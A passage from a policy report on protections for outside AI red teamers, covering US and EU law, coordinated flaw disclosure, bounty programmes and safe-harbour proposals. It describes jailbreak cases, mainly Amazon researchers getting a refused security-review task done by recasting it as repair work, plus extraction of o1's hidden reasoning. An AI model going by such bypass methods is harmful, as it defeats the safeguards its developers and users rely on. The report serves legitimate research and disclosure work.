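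A federal court in Washington had reached a similar result a year earlier in *Sandvig v. Barr*. Researchers wanted to test job websites for discrimination by creating false profiles, which the sites' terms forbade. The court decided that breaking the terms would not by itself violate the Act. The researchers' plan was closer to red teaming than the police officer's search was, because it would have tested how an automated system treated different people.

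Most of a tester's prompts are probably safe under these rulings, because the tester is entitled to use the chatbot and a rude or dangerous answer isn't a closed part of the computer. Hidden material is a harder case. A company could argue that o1's concealed reasoning was a closed area, which the tester entered by using a jailbreak to expose it. The tester could reply that the model itself output the text to someone with a valid account. The Supreme Court also left open whether a contract alone can close off part of a system or whether a technical barrier is required.

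A ban makes the tester's legal position worse. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company collected data through Facebook users' accounts with their consent, and kept going after Facebook told it to stop and blocked it. A federal appeals court held that the company had no authorisation from then on. A banned tester who opens another account to finish the work may be in a similar position, which is a strong practical reason to contest even an unfair ban before trying to get around it.

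### What the Justice Department promised

In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Act for good-faith security research. It also told them not to bring charges merely because someone broke a website's terms, for example by using a false name. A federal prosecutor is therefore unlikely to pursue an ordinary red teamer.

The department's definition, which Longpre and colleagues reproduce, covers work on "a security flaw or vulnerability", so the promise may not protect someone who measures racial bias or collects copied film frames.

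The policy binds only federal prosecutors, and the department can withdraw it. State prosecutors can still use their own computer crime laws, and a company can still sue a tester or close the tester's account. The department also excluded people who call themselves researchers in order to extort money, and that exclusion would apply to the bounty hunter in Anthropic's misuse report.

### The attempt to change copyright law

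Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids people to get past a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, even if they copy nothing. An AI model is software, which can be copyrighted, so a jailbreak might break the law if the model's safeguards count as such a lock. The owner could then sue for damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act without proving any loss.

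Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the Copyright Office, can exempt particular uses. An exemption for security research already existed by 2021, but it concerned security flaws, as the Justice Department's policy did. In the round that ended in October 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research on bias in generative AI models. His supporters widened the proposal to cover research on whether models are trustworthy in general, including harmful and discriminatory outputs.

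HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, and the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, backed the proposal. So did the Justice Department's computer crime section, which wrote to the Copyright Office. The opponents included groups representing film, music and video game companies, whose members had reason to worry that an exemption for getting around locks on AI models might also expose the works used to train those models, or weaken locks elsewhere.

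The Copyright Office recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian followed its advice. The Office accepted that the research was important but concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201. Companies decide who gets an account, what the terms forbid and whom to ban, and a copyright exemption wouldn't change that. The Office suggested that Congress or other agencies were better placed to deal with the problem.

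The reasoning is persuasive about bans, since Midjourney could have closed Southen's account just as quickly if the Librarian had granted the exemption. The researchers could answer that they also worried about copyright lawsuits, and that removing that risk would still have helped. The Office partly addressed this by doubting that several common techniques, including jailbreaks written as ordinary prompts, count as bypassing access controls, though a court could disagree.

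The next set of exemptions is due in October 2027. Anyone who makes the same request will have to show a case in which section 1201 itself, not just a company's ban, stopped the research.

### When OpenAI accused a newspaper of hacking

In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, attaching examples of ChatGPT reproducing long passages from its articles almost word for word. OpenAI said in a February 2024 court filing that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". It claimed that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts, exploited a bug and used deceptive prompts that broke the terms of use.

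The newspaper's lawyers replied that the paper had simply used ChatGPT to look for evidence that OpenAI had copied its work, and that OpenAI's word for this was strange. They also pointed out that OpenAI didn't deny copying the articles.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. If the newspaper made tens of thousands of attempts, its examples are weak evidence of how often an ordinary reader would get a copied article. OpenAI was entitled to raise that, and Marcus and Southen's pictures have the same weakness. But prompting a model many times is not an intrusion. The examples still show that the model could reproduce the text, which it could hardly have done without processing the articles.

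OpenAI made the accusation in a request to dismiss parts of the newspaper's case, but the request didn't depend on it, and OpenAI was not suing the newspaper under the computer intrusion law. In spring 2025 Judge Sidney Stein dismissed some of the claims and allowed the main copyright claims to continue, without ruling that the newspaper had hacked anything. The episode therefore set no legal precedent about prompting. It did show other testers, most of whom have fewer lawyers than The New York Times, that a developer might describe their work as hacking in a court document.

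### European rules on platforms and AI

European customers have a better contract. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which also cover Britain and Switzerland, require the company to act "reasonably and objectively" when it decides to close an account. It must also make reasonable efforts to warn users first so that they can save their data, unless a warning would be inappropriate or dangerous. Consumers can sue in their local courts under local law, with no compulsory arbitration. Under the terms, British users may also have a claim for breach of contract if OpenAI violates the terms when it acts against their account.

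A ban for "unsolicited safety testing" might still meet these standards, because the European terms incorporate the same usage policy. But a court could ask whether OpenAI applied the rule objectively. Evidence that OpenAI banned a critic but not users who entered the same prompts and didn't criticize it publicly would matter much more under the European terms than under the American ones.

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a company that stores content for its users must give them a clear and specific statement of reasons when it suspends an account over illegal content or a breach of its terms. Online platforms, which also spread that content to the public, must give users at least six months to complain through a free internal process, and they may not let software alone decide a complaint. Users who lose can take the dispute to an independent body.

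Southen and Boucher got none of this from Midjourney, and both would have benefited. But legislators designed the Act for services such as social networks and web shops, and a private conversation with a chatbot isn't obviously content that the company stores and publishes for a user. Anthropic reports under the Act only for "certain features" of its chatbot service. OpenAI's Irish company publishes its reports under two articles of the Act, one of which applies to online platforms, so it evidently accepts that some of what it offers is an online platform.

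A user banned for publishing a shared chat would therefore have a stronger claim than one banned for a prompt in a private chat, where most red teaming happens. A user banned for a private prompt could argue that the company closed the whole account, including the features the Act covers, and so must give reasons for the whole closure. The argument is sensible, but it would succeed only if a regulator or court accepted it.

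Under the Act, the European Commission can designate a search engine as very large once it averages 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports that ChatGPT's search function averaged about 185.6 million in the six months to 30 September 2026. Designated services must assess the risks they create and give approved researchers access to certain data. This could eventually help academics who study AI search, but data access wouldn't permit forbidden prompts or reopen a closed account.

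The EU's AI Act gives banned testers only limited help. It requires developers of the most capable models to test them and reduce serious risks, and it lets people complain to the authorities about breaches. It doesn't give outsiders a right to an account. A tester who finds a serious flaw can report it to a regulator, but may be unable to keep testing the model while the regulator investigates.

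Privacy law may help a banned tester get evidence. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, which could include a flag on their account. It also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Losing access to a chatbot might not be serious enough for most people, but a professional tester who lost their income would have a better case. Boucher tried the same approach under Canadian law and had received no answer when The Debrief wrote about him.

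### Consumer law

Consumer law limits some of the terms that hurt banned users most. Under the EU's directive on unfair contract terms, courts can disregard a standard term that creates a significant imbalance against the consumer. The directive's list of suspect terms includes those that let a business end a contract and keep money for services it hasn't yet supplied, and those that let it end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice, unless there are serious grounds. A company would argue that a breach of its safety rules is a serious ground, but it would have to show that the user broke them, which the American terms hardly require.

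OpenAI also lets European customers cancel a purchase within 14 days and get a refund for the remaining period. This helps a tester banned within that time, as when Midjourney banned Southen within hours, but not someone who has paid for years.

In the United States, the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 might apply more directly to retaliation. It voids any term in a standard contract that forbids or penalises honest reviews of a product. Congress passed it after businesses tried to fine customers for bad reviews. The law also protects performance assessments, so a published account of an AI model's flaws looks much like a review under it. If a company ever used a clause on "reputational harms" to ban a critic, the critic could argue that the clause was void to that extent.

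The Act governs what the contract says, and a company that bans a critic can nearly always cite a different clause about safeguards. The Act also wouldn't permit prompts that the company forbids. The user couldn't sue under it, because Congress left enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission and the states. The Commission could also treat a company as deceptive for promising appeals and never reading them, but it chooses its own cases, as the dispute over Facebook and the Ad Observatory showed.

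### Whistleblower laws

Whistleblower laws mostly protect workers against their employers, so they would not cover Boucher, despite The Debrief's headline. California's law on advanced AI models, which took effect in January 2026, bars large developers from retaliating against employees who report serious dangers. It covers staff whose job involves assessing or managing those risks, but not customers who find the same dangers.

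The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025, would protect a wider group, including former employees and contractors. It could cover a red teamer the company hired for a project, but not someone who only has a $20 subscription, because it protects people in a working relationship with the company.

Securities law lets anyone, including an outsider, report to the Securities and Exchange Commission that a company has misled investors, and the person may receive a reward if the tip leads to a large penalty. But the law's protection against retaliation applies to employers who dismiss or mistreat their staff. A tester could in principle earn a reward for showing that a developer had lied to investors about a model's safety, yet have no remedy under that law if the developer closed the tester's account in response.

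The EU's whistleblower directive offers the broadest protection. It covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors, suppliers, volunteers and job applicants, and the AI Act extends it to breaches of the Act's own rules. The directive forbids retaliation, including cancelling a contract for goods or services. A freelance tester who reported a breach while working for a developer, and then lost both the job and the account, could plausibly rely on it.

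An independent academic or journalist would have to argue that testing the chatbot is also work and that the ban is retaliation in the context of that work. This stretches the directive, which is based on the assumption that the person reporting depends on the organisation for a livelihood or career. Some professional red teamers do depend on a few developers in this way, although none of those developers employs them.

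## How should a model flaw be reported, and when should it be published?

Security researchers follow a routine called coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the product's maker first and publishes after an agreed period. AI companies have adopted parts of this routine, but it works poorly for some model flaws.

### How coordinated disclosure works in software

Suppose a researcher discovers that a storage service lets any customer open other customers' files. The two sides would normally go through four steps:

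1. The researcher sends the company a private report with everything its engineers need to repeat the attack.
2. The company acknowledges the report, ideally within days, and its engineers confirm that the attack works.
3. The engineers write a fix and the company sends it to customers. If they need longer than expected, they ask the researcher for more time.
4. The researcher publishes the details once the fix is out, or after about 90 days if it isn't. The company usually credits the researcher and may pay a bounty.

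The 90-day deadline is a convention. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, popularized it, but the team allows only seven days if attackers are already using the vulnerability. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between researchers and companies, normally allows 45 days.

The company gets time to protect its customers before attackers learn of the weakness, and in return it can't keep the weakness secret permanently. The researcher delays publicity in exchange for credit, sometimes money, and a deadline that the company can't ignore. Without the deadline, the company could thank the researcher and leave the flaw unfixed. Customers get a fix, but for up to three months they don't know they are exposed.

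### Where AI flaws differ

The storage attack works every time, so an engineer can confirm it in minutes, but many model flaws appear only sometimes. If an image generator returns a forbidden picture in 2% of attempts, an engineer who tries the prompt 20 times has a 67% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.98^20). The engineer would need about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the flaw at least once. A company could therefore reject a correct report in good faith. Repairs are just as hard to check, because even 100 clean results are consistent with a 3% failure rate.

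Companies that pay for reports set conditions on which ones qualify. Anthropic pays nothing for a security report that lacks the detail its staff need to reproduce the problem. OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March that covers hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent, but only if the attack works at least half the time. That rule excludes flukes, but it also excludes attacks that work one time in ten, which could still hijack about 100 agents if an attacker planted the text in front of 1,000.

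Longpre and Appel point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that a flaw in one company's model is often present in others. Marcus and Southen, for instance, got recognisable film characters from OpenAI's image generator as well as Midjourney's. Software has a similar problem when many products contain the same faulty component, but engineers can usually list those products, whereas nobody has a list of the models a jailbreak works on. Someone who reports a flaw to only one developer, and publishes once that developer has fixed it, may therefore expose the customers of other developers whose models still have it.

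The third step, the fix, causes the most trouble. A software engineer can often correct the faulty lines and leave the rest of the program alone, but a model has no such lines, so its developer retrains it or adds a filter. The filter may block harmless requests and still miss some harmful ones. If no real fix is possible, a 90-day wait only keeps users uninformed for longer, but publishing the method would give people a technique that may keep working indefinitely.

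Some flaws are not security problems. A security team can't decide whether a picture infringes a film studio's copyright. In March 2025, Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excluded output that appeared to be protected by copyright and directed people to a separate reporting channel. A film studio also has an interest in finding out quickly, since a model's maker given 90 days' notice might block the prompts that prove the copying. Bias may show only in a comparison of thousands of answers.

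### Telling the maker first, or publishing at once

The main reason to tell the company first is that a published method reaches malicious users at the same time as the company's engineers. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks takes this into account. One of its four measures is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero, so publishing a jailbreak raises its severity rating. A private report also lets the company correct a tester who has misread a result, and it is useful evidence of good faith if the company later closes the tester's account.

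Journalists have good reasons to publish at once. Their first duty is to readers, some of whom may be using the product that day. A company that gets weeks of notice can block the exact prompt in the story and then say, truthfully, that the prompt doesn't work. It can also close the reporter's account before testing is finished. Somebody else may also publish first. Longpre (2025), in the talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, said that people who find a flaw tend to post it on social media so that nobody scoops them, email one company, or tell no one because they don't know where to report it. Boucher, who had found only a billing address at Midjourney, published his findings on his blog.

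In practice, the two positions are closer than they seem. Reporters usually ask a company for comment a few hours or days before publication, which gives the company short private notice but no say over the date. They can save their evidence before they ask. They can also report that a flaw exists and show examples of the output without publishing the prompt.

How long a tester waits to publish a flaw should depend on what readers could do with the details. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools gets the lowest rating, however public it is. Similarly, knowing a prompt that produces a copied film frame or an unwanted nude makes hardly anyone more dangerous, while artists and parents can act on the news, so a tester has little reason to wait longer than a request for comment takes. Someone who finds a method that unlocks detailed help with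 biological weapons should tell the developer privately and perhaps never publish the method. When a model gives dangerous advice to suicidal users, the harm is already happening, so a tester should tell the company and warn the public within days.

### The 2025 proposal for a standard flaw report

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes adapting the software routine to general-purpose AI. Its 34 authors include specialists in machine learning, law and security, and some worked at Google, Microsoft and the bounty firms HackerOne and Bugcrowd. They want testers to file standard reports under agreed rules, and developers to accept reports of a much wider range of flaws and promise not to sue testers who follow the rules. They also want a shared body to pass each report to everyone the flaw affects.

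A standard report would name the system, give the times of the tests, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and identify the policy it violates. Tags would help the company decide what to address first. For flaws in a model's output, Longpre and Appel recommend also reporting how often the relevant prompts produce the bad output. The form would fill in some fields automatically and leave others optional. On their slides, Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that such a form is hard to design because the information needed depends on whether the flaw has already hurt someone and whether anyone is exploiting it.

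One proposal includes a checklist for testers and calls for each developer to publish its rules of engagement, which set out what testers may do and how. In software, such rules usually tell testers to use their own accounts, avoid disrupting the service and stop if they come across other people's data. AI testers need some additional rules. For example, someone testing an image generator who gets a picture that appears to show a child being abused has to stop, because possessing such pictures is a crime in many countries, even for researchers.

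Longpre and Appel also want developers to accept anonymous reports and to discuss fixes with the people who send them, which a plain company email address doesn't allow. But a company that receives the exact prompts and times can identify the tester's account by searching its logs. A tester who fears a ban would need a promise that the account won't be banned, or an intermediary who withholds those details until the company agrees to that.

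The proposed shared body, a Disclosure Coordination Center, could be that intermediary. It would receive reports and send them to the developers concerned, their data suppliers, the sites that host the models, the makers of apps built on them, and government agencies. The public would learn of a flaw after a delay. The Center would set the delay for sensitive flaws and handle requests for more time.

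This would spare a tester from approaching five companies separately, but it would create other difficulties. A body that held every unrepaired jailbreak would be an obvious target for thieves, and each additional recipient of a report could leak it. If four developers repaired a flaw in a month while a fifth took a year, the Center would have to choose between delaying publication to protect the fifth company's customers and publishing for everyone waiting to read about the problem. Software coordinators face similar choices, which suggests the job is possible, but they can usually expect a fix eventually.

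### A completed report

This invented example follows the proposed fields for an image generator that returns nudity in response to a harmless prompt.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Example Image 4.1, public website, default settings |
| Time of tests | 3 March, 09:10 to 14:45 UTC |
| Description | A request for a picture of adults at a seaside party sometimes returns nude figures, though the prompt mentions neither nudity nor swimming |
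| How to reproduce | Send the attached prompt in a new session each time, without edits; a list of all 400 results is attached |
| Policy violated | The company's rule against nudity |
| Frequency | 11 of 200 pictures (5.5%; 95% confidence interval about 3% to 10%); 0 of 200 when the same party takes place in a ski lodge |
| Harm so far | None known, and no sign of deliberate misuse |
| Tags | Sexual content; likely to reach ordinary users by accident; may affect other image generators |

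The ski lodge pictures help the engineers find the cause. If pictures of the same people are fine indoors in winter, the model probably connects the seaside with nudity. The count helps the engineers check a repair. If they change the filter and then get 200 clean pictures from the original prompt, they can be confident that the change worked, because a model that still failed 5.5% of the time would almost never produce such a run. Neither Boucher nor the outlets that repeated his test gave a count like this, so Midjourney had nothing to compare a repair with.

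The tester in this example needed a day and 400 pictures, and not everyone can do that much testing. A parent who gets one nude picture should be able to report just that picture. The company could then run the 400 attempts itself, more cheaply than any outsider.

### What the main developers accept

Most of the developers' reward programmes are for other kinds of report. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks and general breaches of its content policy that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse. OpenAI decides case by case whether to pay for flaws that lead directly to harm and that it could fix with specific steps, so the nudity report might or might not qualify.

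OpenAI also invites reports of ways to evade its bans and of model output that reveals proprietary information about the model's reasoning. In 2024 it threatened to withdraw o1 from users who tried to get such output. So OpenAI now rewards some of the activities that its usage policy forbids.

OpenAI has a private programme for the most dangerous jailbreaks. It pays up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biology safeguards, double the earlier reward. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) has a similar scope and pays up to $35,000. Anthropic gives accepted testers free access to a version of its latest model with the current safeguards so they can red-team it.

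In exchange, they sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but they may not describe a jailbreak without Anthropic's express consent, even after the company has fixed it. The restriction has no deadline, so this isn't coordinated disclosure. Secrecy is easy to defend for a jailbreak that produces weapons advice and might work again after small changes. But it also means the public learns how well the safeguards work only if Anthropic chooses to tell them.

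Anthropic now takes reports of ordinary security vulnerabilities through a separate programme, its general bug bounty. It has closed its older vulnerability disclosure scheme to new reports.

Google announced a reward programme for its AI products that excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. It still encourages people to report these through the feedback functions inside its products. Google's stated reason is that it doesn't consider a reward programme the right format for problems with content, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. This is partly reasonable, because bounties work best when a finding is either new or a duplicate and a fix either works or doesn't, and bad output is rarely that clear-cut. But a feedback form is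 suited to reporting one bad answer, and somebody with 400 results needs to send all of them and get a reply.

Paying people to report flaws is also much more established for software than for AI. When Google announced the programme, it had paid more than $430,000 in total for AI vulnerabilities. Longpre said in his talk that Google had paid $12 million for software reports in 2024 alone.

Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Anthropic's programme page commits the company to answering a report within a given time. This is a serious gap because a tester who hears nothing for a month can't tell whether engineers are working on a repair or nobody has opened the report, and so can't easily judge when waiting has become pointless. Anthropic did promise in June 2026 to set up a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, but only after the US government had forced two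 of its models off the market over a report from another company.

### Who reported what in the Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted organisations for defensive work.

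Amazon tested Fable that week. It has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and runs Anthropic's models on its cloud service. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report, described the tests in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Amazon's researchers gave the models some code with publicly known vulnerabilities and some with vulnerabilities they had planted. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers presented the task as ordinary repair work. After several manual steps, the researchers had scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability.

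*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of who told whom. Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, adding that the cyber abilities of all the leading models worried him. This account of the calls comes from two unnamed people familiar with Amazon, who had reason to present the calls as almost accidental.

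Other reports complicate this account. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon would say only that governments often seek its advice on security risks, which fits both versions.

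Amazon told Anthropic first, as coordinated disclosure requires. But Fable had been public for only two days when Jassy spoke to Bessent, so Anthropic had hardly any time to investigate. Telling a government about a flaw doesn't make it public, and Longpre and colleagues would also send some reports to government agencies. But nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak had to be before officials should act, or how long the developer should get to respond.

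On Friday afternoon the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. A source at the company told Axios that the call came at 1 p.m. and included no details of the threat. An official said the government had already spent hours that day asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable. David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, later wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. Both sides may be describing the same conversation, since Amodei was arguing that the bypass was too narrow to justify a withdrawal. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

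The Commerce Department's order, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence from the government and had examined a report that it "believe[d]" was the basis of the order. Anthropic was thus partly guessing at the complaint when deciding whether to recall its main product, whereas in coordinated disclosure the maker starts with a written report.

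Amazon's finding may not have been the main cause. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pressing for export controls before Fable came out, and that officials distrusted Anthropic because it had given more organisations access to Mythos than they had approved. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with it. Nobody has shown that attackers were using the jailbreak. Active use would have been a good reason to hurry, and software researchers also shorten their deadlines when attackers are already exploiting a flaw.

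### The attack on Moussouris, and the replies

Anthropic had privately asked Moussouris for her opinion of Amazon's report. She runs Luta Security, which helps organisations handle vulnerability reports. She co-wrote the international standards on disclosing and handling vulnerabilities and created the Pentagon's first bug bounty. She also sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

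After Moussouris, the expert Anthropic had enlisted, criticised the order, Axios reported that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". The remark wasn't attributed to a named official. Fortune (2026) took the Axios story to suggest that her involvement might have helped to bring on the controls. But Axios placed her involvement after the models went offline, in which case it can't have caused the controls. Her account suggests that she received the flaw report earlier, though there is no evidence that officials knew. She also said that Anthropic wasn't paying her, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026).

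Moussouris's politics have no bearing on the technical dispute, which anyone with the report could settle by giving the same tasks to other models. The remark is still a warning to outside experts. She had only given a second opinion on a flaw she neither found nor published, and a fair process for judging flaws needs second opinions.

Moussouris argued that Fable had done what defenders need, which is to repair code and check the repair, and that no one had really bypassed its safeguards. Her second point is weaker than her first. In the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, she said the researchers "were trying to bypass the Fable guardrails". Fable had refused the direct request, and Anthropic later called the technique a bypass, though a minor one that exposed only routine defensive work.

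Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. It had over 40 signatories on the Sunday after the order, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and nearly 150 by the time Axios published *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. The signatories argued that other American and Chinese models could do the same things and that the order took the best tools away from defenders.

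In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), Stamos said Amazon had done nothing wrong, since a company that hosts a model shares responsibility for its safety and may run such tests routinely. He blamed the government for enforcing an unwritten standard. When regulators ground a Boeing aircraft, he said, Boeing knows why and knows what it must repair. He thought officials had issued the order either because they overreacted to something they didn't fully understand or because they wanted an excuse to punish a company they disliked.

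Hardly any of the letter's signatories had read Amazon's report, which weakened the letter. Moussouris, who signed it, believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, and Anthropic had chosen her. Many signatories also worked for companies that wanted to use the model, and Stamos works for an AI security start-up. The signatories were well qualified to say what other models could do, but those who hadn't seen the report were less able to say that it showed no "real risk".

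### The repair and its cost

Anthropic later tested the claim about other models. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight it tried, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and the claim favoured it, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could check the results.

It also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, and acknowledged that the classifier would wrongly block ordinary coding and debugging more often. Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour couldn't "meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defenders. She underestimated how well the technique could be blocked, but she was right that a fix would make the model less useful. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing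 them, and Fable returned the next day.

On the same day, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable and said it was working on the severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Each jailbreak is rated from 0 to 4 based on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to obtain. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0, and the other factors aren't scored. Amazon's technique would probably get a 0, judging by Anthropic's own findings. A common scale would have given both sides something more definite to argue about in June. But a developer that rates jailbreaks of its own model has an interest in low ratings, so outside reviewers would need to see the reports and check the ratings.

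The dispute may also make developers less willing to share information. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), an unnamed legal expert asked why a developer would cooperate with government testing if a result it considered wrong could lead to such drastic action. The same fear could make companies less welcoming to outside testers, whose reports might also reach officials.

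Anthropic has nevertheless promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to join a federal vulnerability clearinghouse planned under an executive order of 2 June. Axios expects the clearinghouse to sort jailbreak reports too. If it does, it could do part of the work that Longpre and colleagues want from a coordination centre, as long as officials give the developer the written report and time to answer it before they act.

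## What protection has been proposed for outside testers, and who offers it?

A tester who follows every step of coordinated disclosure can still lose their account or hear from the company's lawyers. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue people who test in good faith under stated rules. The second, a technical safe harbour, is not to ban such people, or to restore their accounts if they are banned. The researchers hoped the two together would reduce the chilling effect on testing.

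### How strong the evidence of a chilling effect is

Fear of a ban affects both whether researchers start testing and what they do with their findings. According to Longpre and colleagues, some researchers share a method only with close contacts because they don't know whether they may publish it. Other scientists then can't repeat the work, and the public learns of the most sensitive flaws late. Researchers also disagreed about basic etiquette, such as whether to warn the company first and whether to release the prompts. Neither promise would stop a developer from refusing to hire a tester who had upset it, another possible fear that Longpre mentioned in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk about the proposal.

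This evidence is informal, and nobody counted how many projects researchers delayed or dropped. The paper also lists about twenty outside studies that exposed flaws in released models, so the fear didn't stop everyone. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) answered in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a memo for the US Congress, that laboratories with direct connections to the companies do much of this research, and that thousands of less connected researchers may be unwilling to take the risk. That would explain why many studies appear despite the fear, but they gave no figures for either group.

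Later work hasn't filled the gap. Muir, Burnat and Joinson (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. They found that the restrictions varied a lot in strictness and detail, and caused particular difficulties for security research and computational social science. They did not study how researchers respond to the terms. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) claims, with a single citation, that developers have targeted AI researchers over their work and that some researchers were told to redact findings. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief on the 2024 paper, says companies "often" block safety research through their terms or by suspending people who report flaws, but the paper itself described one case and withheld the details of the rest.

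Nobody seems to have published a survey of how much AI testing people have abandoned, though such a survey is possible. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 Ars Technica article in which more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying the social network X because they feared Elon Musk might sue them. A similar survey about AI would have to reach people who never began a project, for instance by asking everyone at a machine learning conference whether they had dropped a study of a closed model, and why.

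The missing numbers matter more for some promises than for others. A company that never meant to sue testers gives up almost nothing by promising not to, so weak evidence is enough to justify asking for that promise. Protecting testers from bans takes more work because someone has to decide who qualifies, so it would help to know whether fear of retaliation stops ten studies a year or a thousand.

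### The promise not to sue

The draft promise covers anyone who does good-faith research and follows the company's vulnerability disclosure policy, which is its published rules for outsiders who test its systems and report what they find. The company would commit itself to four things:

- It won't bring a claim under American copyright law against testers for getting around its technical safeguards.
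- It will treat the testing as "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and similar state laws.
- It will waive any part of its terms of service that forbids the testing, but only for research under the policy.
- If someone else sues the tester, it will take steps to make known that the research was in good faith.

The authorisation clause gives testers the most protection against an accusation of hacking, because a company that approved the testing in advance can hardly call it an intrusion later. Without the waiver, the company could still sue for breach of contract.

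The clause on third-party lawsuits offers the least protection. The company would vouch for the tester but wouldn't pay for a lawyer. A film studio could still sue, and prosecutors could still bring charges, because a company can only give up its own claims. Longpre and colleagues want governments to issue guidance on testing that produces illegal output, or to protect such testing where appropriate.

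In return, testers would follow the usual rules of coordinated disclosure and test only the systems the policy covers. If they came across other people's data, they would report it at once and delete their copies.

### The promise not to ban

A company that promised not to sue testers could still close their accounts, so Longpre and colleagues proposed a separate promise. Under it, the company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, and would not limit research merely because the results might hurt its interests. It would also run an access programme with independent and timely review, offer a transparent appeal, and reinstate researchers it had wrongly penalised.

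A company can make "reasonable efforts" and its misuse classifier can still make mistakes, so the duty to reinstate is the firmer protection. But the draft doesn't mention refunds or the return of a user's prompt history, and both mattered to people Midjourney banned.

The company could keep this promise by letting others approve testers in advance. Universities, government bodies or nonprofits would vouch for their own researchers, who would use the model through keys issued to that organisation. The company could trace any misuse of a key, and the organisation would be responsible for it. The University of Michigan had played a similar role for academics studying Meta's social media data. For AI, Longpre and colleagues suggested starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, an American programme that shares computing resources with researchers. They conceded that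 a company could undermine the arrangement by choosing very few partners or leaving out its critics.

The alternative is to review bans afterwards. An appendix to the paper sketches how this could work:

1. The tester registers the project beforehand, giving a name, an institution, a timetable and the forbidden topics the work will touch.
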